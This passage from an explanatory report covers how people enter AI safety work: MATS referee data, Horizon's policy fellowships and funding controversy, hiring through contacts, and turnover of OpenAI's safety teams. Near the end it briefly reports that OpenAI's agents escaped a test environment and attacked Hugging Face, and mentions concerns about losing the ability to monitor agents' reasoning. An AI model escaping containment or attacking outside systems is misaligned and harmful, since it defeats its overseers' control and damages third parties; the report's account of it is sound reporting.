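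| Where a referee worked | Ranked, with such a referee (10.0) | Ranked, without (10.0) | Mentors' score, with (9.0) | Mentors' score, without (9.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% of 250 | 7.2% | 7.65 (32 people) | 7.31 (54 people) |
| Government or policy organisation | 12.2% of 147 | 8.3% | 7.30 (5) | 7.45 (81) |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% of 772 | 7.1% | 7.18 (40) | 7.67 (46) |
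| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% of 223 | 8.4% | 7.44 (10) | 7.44 (76) |
| AI industry | 10.2% of 324 | 8.3% | 7.19 (21) | 7.52 (65) |
| University, other science | 9.7% of 444 | 8.3% | 7.90 (9) | 7.38 (77) |
| Other industry | 4.4% of 296 | 9.2% | 7.15 (5) | 7.46 (81) |

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation had by far the biggest advantage. In the table, those with a government referee had a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being ranked, although the written summary reports a lower chance. Only applicants with referees from other industries had a clearly lower chance.

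Part of the gap between 19.6% and 7.2% has nothing to do with referees. The comparison group includes 412 people with no classified referee, many of whom had dropped out or failed before they would normally have supplied one. Mentors ranked only 3 of them. Excluding these people raises the comparison group's rate from 7.2% to about 8.9%.

The larger problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both of the things being compared. The obvious candidate here is experience. Someone with a referee at an AI safety organisation has usually worked on AI safety already, and mentors might want that experience whoever the referee was. Mentors who never read a reference could still rank 20% of applicants with previous AI safety research and 6% of everyone else. If 95% of applicants with a safety referee had that experience, and 10% of the others did, these mentors would rank 19.3% of applicants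 with a safety referee and 7.4% of those without. Those are almost exactly the observed rates. The proportions in this example are invented, but they show that we can't tell from the gap alone whether a reference influenced anyone.

MATS tried to narrow the question by looking only at the empirical-track applicants who had reached the mentors. Pick one ranked and one unranked person from this group at random, and guess that whoever has a safety referee is the ranked one, tossing a coin if they are the same on this point. You would be right about 57% of the time. With everything MATS knew about the number and type of referees, you would be right about 63% of the time. That's better than chance, but not by much. The calculation also left out applicants' skills and experience, so it doesn't remove the confounding. (MATS puts this group at 791 people here and at 638 in its table of stages, another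 reason not to lean on the exact figures.)

The results for cohort 9.0 could in principle show whether mentors were right to trust these referees. If mentors had been admitting weak candidates because a colleague vouched for them, fellows with safety referees should have done worse than other fellows. They did slightly better, by about a third of a point.

That's mildly reassuring, but the groups were small (32 and 54 people). If individual scores typically vary by about 1.5 points either side of the average, which is a plausible assumption, two groups of this size with no real difference between them would differ by a third of a point or more about one time in three. The rest of the table gives another reason not to base a theory on these differences. Fellows with a referee from a university AI department scored about half a point lower than other fellows, a bigger difference than the one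 for safety referees, although mentors in the next cohort were more likely to rank applicants with a university AI referee.

MATS also tested whether knowing that a fellow had a safety referee helped predict mentors' evaluations. Among 59 fellows, reviewers' scores from the application stage explained about 18% of the variation in those evaluations. Adding whether the fellow had a safety referee didn't change that figure, even in the third decimal place. This is probably because reviewers had already scored applicants on their motivation to work on AI safety, which captures much of the same information. If reviewers had read the references before scoring, their scores might also reflect some of the referees' influence.

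Mentors' evaluations are an imperfect measure of fellows' ability. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor could account for 69% of the variation in these scores in cohort 9.0, and between 60% and 66% in the three cohorts before that. If the four scores were unrelated, the figure would be little more than 25%. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every separate score. Some of the overlap could be real, since a capable researcher may well be good at several things. Either way, a mentor's evaluation mostly reflects their overall opinion of the fellow, and mentors had usually chosen those fellows themselves. A mentor who took someone on because a trusted colleague praised her may still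 be influenced by that praise when he evaluates her work.

Other information from the application form isn't much better at predicting evaluations. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, education, test results and reviewers' scores together explained 8% of the variation in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0, with fewer than 70 fellows in each case. The coding test predicted admission well but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Some of that is expected, because most people who did badly on the test weren't admitted, so mentors never rated them. The weak results for referees therefore don't mean that a standard test would do better.

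All of these comparisons use only the referee's workplace, not what the referee wrote. They treat a lukewarm letter from an AI safety organisation the same as an enthusiastic one, and a calibrated reference the same as a letter from a stranger. To find out whether referees' praise is informative, MATS would need to analyse the letters themselves, as the study of economics PhD applicants did.

### Where fellows go next

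MATS says it has supported more than 440 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. A longer version of the same announcement limits the 80% to people who finished before 2025. That is a fairer way to count, since recent fellows may still be in the extension, but the shorter version omits the restriction.

An earlier survey produced a similar figure. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covered the first four MATS programmes, and 78% of the 72 alumni who replied described their work as AI alignment research, meaning research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. But those 72 were only 46% of the alumni. The true share is presumably somewhere between about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, and about 90%, if all of them did. In the same report, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first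 interview round. MATS also listed three alumni who were at least partly helping to make AI more capable, two of them at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

None of this shows how much MATS contributed, because nearly everyone who applies already wants to work on AI safety. A better test would compare people who got a place with people who narrowly missed one, such as the 63 applicants to Cohort 10.0 whom mentors ranked but who went on the waiting list.

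In 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They gave these answers:

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Alumni named skills most often in the table, although the accompanying summary says that connections and a stronger résumé dominated and that people named skills less often. The summary is right only if the résumé, connections and references are counted together, which makes 75 of 126 mentions. Counted that way, alumni credited MATS with making them more visible and trusted more than twice as often as with making them better researchers, but a stronger résumé may itself reflect a good paper written during the programme.

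The 123 respondents were self-selected, and MATS warns that they are probably more engaged and successful than alumni in general. The survey could overstate how much mentors' references help, because fellows whose mentors declined to recommend them are less likely to respond. It could also understate the effect, because people often never find out that a mentor recommended them and may prefer to credit their own skills. The survey's employment figures are too odd to use. For the 18 respondents in cohort 8.1, for example, they show 94% working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at one of the leading AI companies.

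So at most 21 people thought their mentor's reference had helped. MATS has also interviewed hiring managers about how they view such references.

### Funded fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, has run a similar fellowship in policy since 2022. It pays people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and related fields to work in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

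According to the call for the 2027 fellowship in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), anyone eligible can apply, and Horizon assesses candidates through written questions, interviews, a short paid work test and reference checks. Successful candidates train part-time from January to March in how government works and how to write for policymakers. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people from the policy world.

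Fellows then decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice. Nearly all fellows find a place, and most get several offers. The host supervises their work, and Horizon pays a base rate of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows. Placements last 6 months for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, and 12 months for everyone else, with the possibility of a second term.

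Horizon is a sponsor in much the same way as Hannah's supervisor, but it also pays the salary. A congressional office that would hesitate to spend its budget on an unknown engineer can try one for a year at little cost. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, has said that this was the aim. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that when he was hiring for a Washington think tank, it seemed risky to take on technical people with no policy experience. He added that someone had recently compared Horizon's work to a dating app, because government managers and technical experts often wanted to work together but weren't finding each other.

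Horizon states that over 90% of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy and government. As with MATS, the figure isn't compared with outcomes for similar people who missed out, and Horizon looks for applicants who already want this kind of career. But if the figure is even roughly right, the first placement matters a great deal. Instead of advertising a permanent job and comparing strangers, an office can consider someone it has watched for a year.

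This kind of arrangement is older than AI policy. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among many outside programmes, including ones in health, geology and veterans' affairs. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress, another nonprofit, has placed 140 technologists in Congress, and that its founder modelled it on a long-running scheme for health professionals. About two-thirds of its fellows moved into public service or nonprofits afterwards. Placement can give a newcomer access that would normally take years to earn. One TechCongress fellow, Victoria Houed, had hoped to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

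### The dispute over Horizon's funding

Horizon's main early supporter was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long funded work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

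One critic in the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network would draw lawmakers towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the biggest companies. Another, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. He called Horizon's case a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

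Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and that neither it nor its grantees were acting for financial gain. Its $30 million for OpenAI had been a grant for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic but promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said Horizon didn't pursue particular policies, test applicants' views on long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. The offices that responded said fellows worked under senior staff and elected members made the decisions.

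The funding isn't in dispute. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. This is the best evidence that the funding might have affected who became a fellow. The document also expressed support for ideological diversity and said that no particular worldview was required. By the time of the article, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this wording. That suggests the funder's priorities had some influence on the first call for applicants, but it isn't evidence that Horizon rejected anyone for disagreeing.

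There is less evidence that fellows changed policy. They attended meetings and helped with bills, as congressional staff do, but Politico didn't identify a provision that would have been different without them. The interests of the funder and the companies were also less closely aligned than Stretton's complaint implied. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing a few months earlier. In a summary for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", but "covertly" was an overstatement because Horizon's website named the fellows and gave their backgrounds. Skaggs still had a point that someone who met a fellow in a senator's office might not know who was ultimately paying the fellow.

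In his Chronicle of Philanthropy interview that November, Zwetsloot added that Horizon's policy was to refuse money from donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes, and that Open Philanthropy would be one of several funders. But Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation, so it may well have depended on one couple even if it had several donors.

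The Examiner returned to Horizon's influence in 2025, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to Horizon's profiles, one former fellow's work on the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported such export controls, and another fellow researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on it. But many people who worry about China's armed forces favour the same controls, so Banks could easily have reached this position without a fellow. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and someone close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls.

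A donor could have an effect even if every fellow were scrupulous and every host independent. Hosts choose fellows from the people Horizon presents, and the donors' money determines how many there are and in which subjects. A senator can get an expert on catastrophic AI risk for free but may have to find and pay for an expert on bias in hiring software. Horizon's fellows cover a broader range of subjects than its critics suggest, and Zwetsloot gave auditing AI tools for fairness as an example. But settling how closely the supply of experts matched what offices wanted would require a full list of fellows' subjects and hosts' requests.

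Whether fellowships do harm also depends on what hosts would have done without them. In the 1990s Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it technical advice for more than two decades. Without enough expert staff, lawmakers rely more on briefings from AI companies, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly a good thing, but questioned why Congress relied on them when it could hire the experts itself. Zwetsloot told Politico in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

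## Hiring and promotion into safety roles at AI companies

When a former fellow applies for a job, the employer has to decide how much weight to give the mentor's recommendation. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews and wrote them up, concluded that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them or hearing strong praise from a trusted colleague. He called direct collaboration with a calibrated reference "the dominant hiring signal", ahead of credentials, interviews and publications.

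### Why employers are so selective

Teichman attributes this to a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation may have good applicants and money to pay them but nobody to manage them. Employers therefore look for people who can already set their own research direction. A bad hire hurts the employer by using up supervision time it can't replace.

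BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes much the same preference. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers at small organisations. They wanted people who could run a project with little help and who cared a lot about AI risk.

In the worked example with 1,000 applicants, a work test was as informative as the referee's endorsement, so an employer satisfied with a 40% chance that a hire is strong could accept either one. An employer who wants to be 80% sure will hire only people who have both, unless it gives the others a second, independent test. A shortage of supervisors therefore makes references decisive mainly where employers don't have time to test people more thoroughly.

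Some of Teichman's interviewees did want more testing. They said a three-month fellowship is often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials used purely for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

Interviewees found ordinary academic references unhelpful, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Teichman suggests that mentors instead give fellows a structured evaluation at the end of the fellowship, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. But MATS mentors' existing scores show a halo effect, so employers may not learn much more from a longer form than from a short one.

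Teichman warns that the report is a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and because it supplies mentors' references, it benefits if employers trust them. The shortage of supervisors is also uneven, since some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get approval for the posts. The "dominant signal" may therefore describe small nonprofits better than big AI companies.

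### Safety jobs filled from inside

At the companies that build the most capable models, research and production are separate kinds of safety work. Researchers try out new ideas. Production engineers build those ideas into a live system and must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to Teichman, companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for production jobs because they already know the company's systems and standards. Outsiders with a specific skill, such as evaluating language models, have a better chance in research.

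A reference from Hannah's mentor could therefore get her onto a research team but would probably not help her join the engineers who install the safeguards. Those engineers are more likely to have transferred from another team in the company, whose manager could describe their work to the new manager. That conversation is also a calibrated reference, and probably a better informed one than any mentor could give an outside employer. Because of these transfers, the people who put safety measures into practice have mostly spent years working on the company's other products.

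### Strangers with something to show

Employers sound more open to newcomers in *Survey results*, which summarises what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations told the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Several said that a short course or fellowship can sufficiently prepare someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience, though not for technical research. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. An employer who needs one of these people would find it hard to insist on a reference from someone it already trusts.

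The leaders also advised applicants to publish their work and to get to know people at events, especially in Washington. A public project lets a stranger check the applicant's work, while a personal contact can tell an employer how the applicant behaves over a year. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many leaders made most of these points, and it runs a job board, so it has some reason to encourage applicants.

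Public work can also attract employers before a candidate applies. In a 2023 personal post, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, the head of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, wrote about being asked several times to apply for a job or help with a project. Almost everyone who asked mentioned something on the author's blog. Most statistics would count these approaches as closed recruitment, even though nobody had vouched for the candidate.

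### How many jobs go unadvertised

Nobody seems to have measured how many jobs employers fill without an open competition, so the available figures are guesses. The Field Building Blog, which covers recruitment into AI safety, "wouldn't be surprised" if the share were as high as 30% to 50% of paid roles in the movement. A commenter with a similar impression suggested more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. The two guesses are compatible if somewhere between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior, but that doesn't show that either is accurate.

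Besides closed hiring rounds, the 30% to 50% guess also covers volunteers who become paid staff, contractors whom an organisation decides to keep, and people who raise money for their own projects. The share for closed rounds alone must therefore be lower. A volunteer hired after six months of good work has passed a long test, even though the employer never advertised the job. The guess also concerns a movement made up largely of nonprofits, and may be quite wrong for a company with thousands of employees and a recruitment department.

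According to the blog, people who apply only to advertised jobs cut their chances roughly in half. That would be true only if they were as likely to succeed in a closed round as in an open one. A newcomer whom no hiring manager has heard of has almost no chance in a closed round, so she loses very little by ignoring closed rounds. The advice suits people who already have contacts much better than the newcomers it is meant for, unless those newcomers can make contacts first.

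Closed hiring rounds save managers time. In a hypothetical open round with 100 applicants, a manager spends 15 minutes on each application, an hour marking each of ten work tests, and six hours interviewing each of five finalists, for a total of 65 hours. If the manager instead spends five hours calling colleagues and interviews five people they suggest, the total is 35 hours. The blog also describes open rounds as slow, and gives two other reasons for closed rounds: the field is small, and managers believe that their contacts already know most of the eligible people. According to the blog, the community relies too much on personal connections.

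However, one manager who commented on the post, from a small AI safety and governance group, had deliberately tried to hire beyond insiders because they thought the field did too much in-group hiring. Applicants didn't need to know the community's people, events or vocabulary, but they had to take AI risk seriously and believe that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon. A wider search can therefore still produce a team that agrees on the main questions.

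### The argument that the best candidates win

Apollo's head takes a more favourable view, describing hiring in the field in a 2023 post as mostly meritocratic, with some luck and a small advantage for people with connections. In 2022 the author applied to several organisations and reached the final stages more than once, but never got an offer. In 2023 the author ran between 70 and 100 interviews for Apollo and was surprised by how quickly a well-designed question exposes the limits of someone's knowledge.

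A rejected candidate who defends the hiring process is more convincing than a successful one, but it's easy to find reasons for a decision once you know how it turned out. After each rejection, the author suspected that the person hired might just have been well connected, then, on learning who it was, immediately decided that the organisation had chosen correctly. The author often knew that person, because the community is small. These comparisons were between people who were already in the network and had passed the first screening.

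Both views could therefore be right. Interviews may be good at picking the best of five finalists while contacts still affect which five people get that far. To test this, an employer would have to interview a random sample of the applicants it normally rejects on paper and see how they do. Neel Nanda has done something close to this when choosing his MATS trainees. In a comment on the post, he called CV screening very noisy. He gives applicants a ten-hour task and accepts many who look mediocre on paper, while rejecting some who look excellent.

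### Where a personal tie can enter

Candidates and hiring managers describe a fairly standard hiring process. Desirable jobs at technology companies probably attract more than 100 applications each, according to Apollo's head, and employers interview successful candidates for 3 to 10 hours.

A candidate is most likely to be overlooked at the first stage, when someone reads her CV. A message from her mentor to the hiring manager may not make her look better, but it will probably make the manager read the CV properly. She then has a screening interview about what she wants to work on. Organisations' published work tends to be at least three months out of date, so a friend on the team could tell her what it is doing now, and she would sound better informed than an equally able candidate with no contacts there.

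Technical interviews and work tests leave the least room for favouritism, since interviewers can check whether the code runs. A friend who has been through the process could still tell a candidate what to prepare. Apollo's head advises candidates to decide in advance not to ask for this kind of help. In the research interview, candidates present their past work. If a candidate's mentor is a co-author whose papers the interviewers admire, they may rate the candidate more highly as a result.

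The last interview is usually with the candidate's future manager or someone more senior, and it varies most. For Apollo's head it was sometimes a friendly chat about research interests and sometimes a detailed examination on the alignment problem. Employers often use this stage to ask about values too. The Field Building Blog lists questions that managers ask themselves about a candidate, such as whether she has thought about catastrophic risks, whether she will fit the culture, and how much they will have to argue with her about strategy. A candidate who learned the field from the manager's friends will tend to do well on the strategy question, whatever her ability.

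Some organisations add a trial. One flew its two finalists to the office for a week to work alongside the team. A trial gives the employer direct evidence, so references should matter less. But the manager may have phoned Hannah's mentor before the first interview, and what he said will then influence every later judgement. An employer that wanted independent evidence would check references last, or at least keep them from the interviewers until they had written down their scores.

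### The Preparedness post at OpenAI

Appointing the head of a safety team differs from hiring a researcher because a few executives decide and the candidates are often people they already work with. OpenAI's Preparedness team has an unusually full public record. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, the team tracks AI threats that could become extremely severe and tries to keep safeguards adequate. It also maintains the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on testing models for such dangers.

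The first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without a public announcement, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. The Information reported that the move came days before a group of US senators wrote to the chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety concerns. One anonymous former senior employee, who was in a position to know, told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

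Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, ran the team day to day. In spring 2025 Quiñonero Candela left to become what he called an intern on a healthcare project, and wanted to return to writing code after years in management. This change also became public through his own LinkedIn post, about three weeks later. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year employee, chaired it. The group's leaders rotate after one-year terms, which makes it less dependent on any one person, but OpenAI's published framework didn't name the group's members.

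The post then seems to have stood empty for about ten months. In late December 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI was hiring a new head of preparedness and invited people to apply (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). The listing offered $555,000 a year plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job included testing for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds, and it sat within Safety Systems, the larger organisation responsible for OpenAI's safety work.

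Less than six weeks later, in early February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro had got the job. Scandinaro had been on a safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). He had spent about nine months at the company, after almost three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role".

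Altman acted as Scandinaro's sponsor by appointing him, but that doesn't make the appointment favouritism. Altman's praise came after the decision, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the two men already knew each other. The public advertisement gave outsiders a better chance than they appear to have had when OpenAI previously replaced Mądry and Quiñonero Candela. But it's unclear how many people applied, or whether Scandinaro answered the advertisement or someone at OpenAI asked him to apply. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether he was the best candidate without knowing who the others were.

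### What happened to the post in 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the reorganisation that followed. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety, a new title, and the safety teams began reporting to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

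A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied this the next day. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided. The disagreement is over whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

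That division matters more than the word to someone trying to work out who is responsible. Jain may well have an overall view of catastrophic risks, but she also runs the rest of safety. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, so he is presumably one of the three research leaders. If the Financial Times is right, he led the team for about six months. Neither of his predecessors led it for much longer than eight months.

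By August, Jain held the top safety post and Glaese was above her. The spokesperson left out the word "interim", but it is unclear whether the search had finished or the company had stopped using the word.

### Three teams that closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

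Other safety staff also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He described the departures as people giving up one by one. John Schulman, another co-founder, who led work on alignment, left for Anthropic the same month.

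OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason. Part of the team's work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage didn't say where the rest of the staff would go.

The third was the mission alignment team, which was meant to promote OpenAI's stated aim that AGI benefit everyone. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. Platformer's writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival, but later reports agree about the closure.

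### Do safety teams need a senior backer?

These stories suggest that a safety team lasts only as long as someone powerful is behind it. If that were true, teams should close when their leader goes and survive when the leader stays. OpenAI's record since 2024 is more mixed:

| Team and date | The leader | The team |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resigned | Closed |
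| Preparedness, July 2024 | OpenAI moved Mądry to other work | Continued under Quiñonero Candela |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Brundage resigned | Closed |
| Safety Systems, 2024 | Lilian Weng left | Continued under Heidecke |
| Preparedness, spring 2025 | Quiñonero Candela moved to other work | Work spread across several teams |
| Mission alignment, early 2026 | Achiam stayed, with a new title | Closed |
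| Safety Systems, July 2026 | Heidecke left | Continued under Jain |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Scandinaro stayed, with a narrower subject | Work divided; OpenAI denies closing it |

Of four teams whose leader left the company, two closed and two continued. When the leader stayed but changed jobs, only one team of four carried on much as before. So a leader's departure doesn't predict what happens to the team.

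A backer might also be someone above the team, such as the chief executive. Altman had publicly announced the appointments of both Achiam and Scandinaro, and he was still in charge when OpenAI closed Achiam's team and split up Scandinaro's work. Both men kept a place at the company, at least for a while, so Altman seems to have supported them rather than their teams. Superalignment is a harder case for the theory. A co-founder jointly led it, but it still didn't get its computing power, so having a senior backer was evidently not enough.

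Kokotajlo resigned before Sutskever and Leike did, so people were already leaving while the team still had its leaders. Leike and Brundage both complained about conditions that had existed before they left. It's at least as likely that the executives' loss of interest in the team led its leaders to leave as that the leaders' departure deprived the team of its protection.

A simpler explanation for the closure of safety teams is that OpenAI reorganises often. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the safety departures alongside many others. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after about eight months, and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also left. In April the company lost its product chief, the head of its video tool Sora and a senior technical executive on a single day. If commercial teams break up as often as safety teams do, the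 safety closures need no special explanation. Nobody has published that comparison, which would require a list of OpenAI's teams since 2023 with their start and end dates.

OpenAI explains the changes as integration. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave a similar reason for the changes to Preparedness, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This reasoning has some merit, because a team that sees a model only just before launch can do little except object. Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product. If Glaese is responsible for research progress as well as safety, Jain can hold up a model only if Glaese agrees or someone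 higher up supports Jain, which would make a senior backer more important than before.

The type of work may matter too. Safety Systems has survived two changes of leader, and it does work OpenAI needs to release a model, such as training models to follow safety rules. The teams that closed were mostly thinking about AI that didn't exist yet. A company preparing to go public, as OpenAI was in 2026, might well keep the first kind of team and break up the second regardless of who supported whom. Gizmodo, which is scathing about the turnover, concedes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI pushed out safety staff to launch products faster.

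Sponsorship doesn't explain some recent departures. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned in October 2026 and blamed the pace of launches. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought that a company sprinting from launch to launch could not be careful enough. His objection would apply equally to a team with an excellent sponsor.

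At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "significant breach of trust". Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders can't settle this, but if Korbak's account is accurate, his job depended on the head of safety's personal trust, and he had no written reason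 he could challenge.

The evidence for the backer theory is weak for individual patrons and stronger for the top of the company. Altman and a few other executives create these teams, choose who leads them and decide when to close them, and none of the changes in the table appears to have needed anyone else's consent. All eight changes happened at one company, so we can't tell from them whether safety leaders at Anthropic or Google DeepMind are more secure.

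Written rules would make a safety post less dependent on executives' goodwill. The rotating chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a modest example. The company's rules for outside assessors go further. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and disputes. A similar rule for OpenAI's own safety leaders might require it to advertise the post, give the holder a fixed term, and publish the reasons for any removal. Such a rule would take little effort to adopt and would make it harder for executives to leave a post empty for ten months.

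## Seats on the boards that oversee AI companies

The executives who choose an AI company's safety leaders answer to its board of directors, which appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors therefore have more formal power over safety than anyone else outside management. Companies rarely advertise these seats. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its existing directors usually choose new ones, so money and personal connections can strongly influence who gets a seat. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit board still controlled its business in 2023.

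### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that later funded Horizon's fellows, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, but Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

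OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this proposal. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI labs, safety organisations and their own technical advisers.

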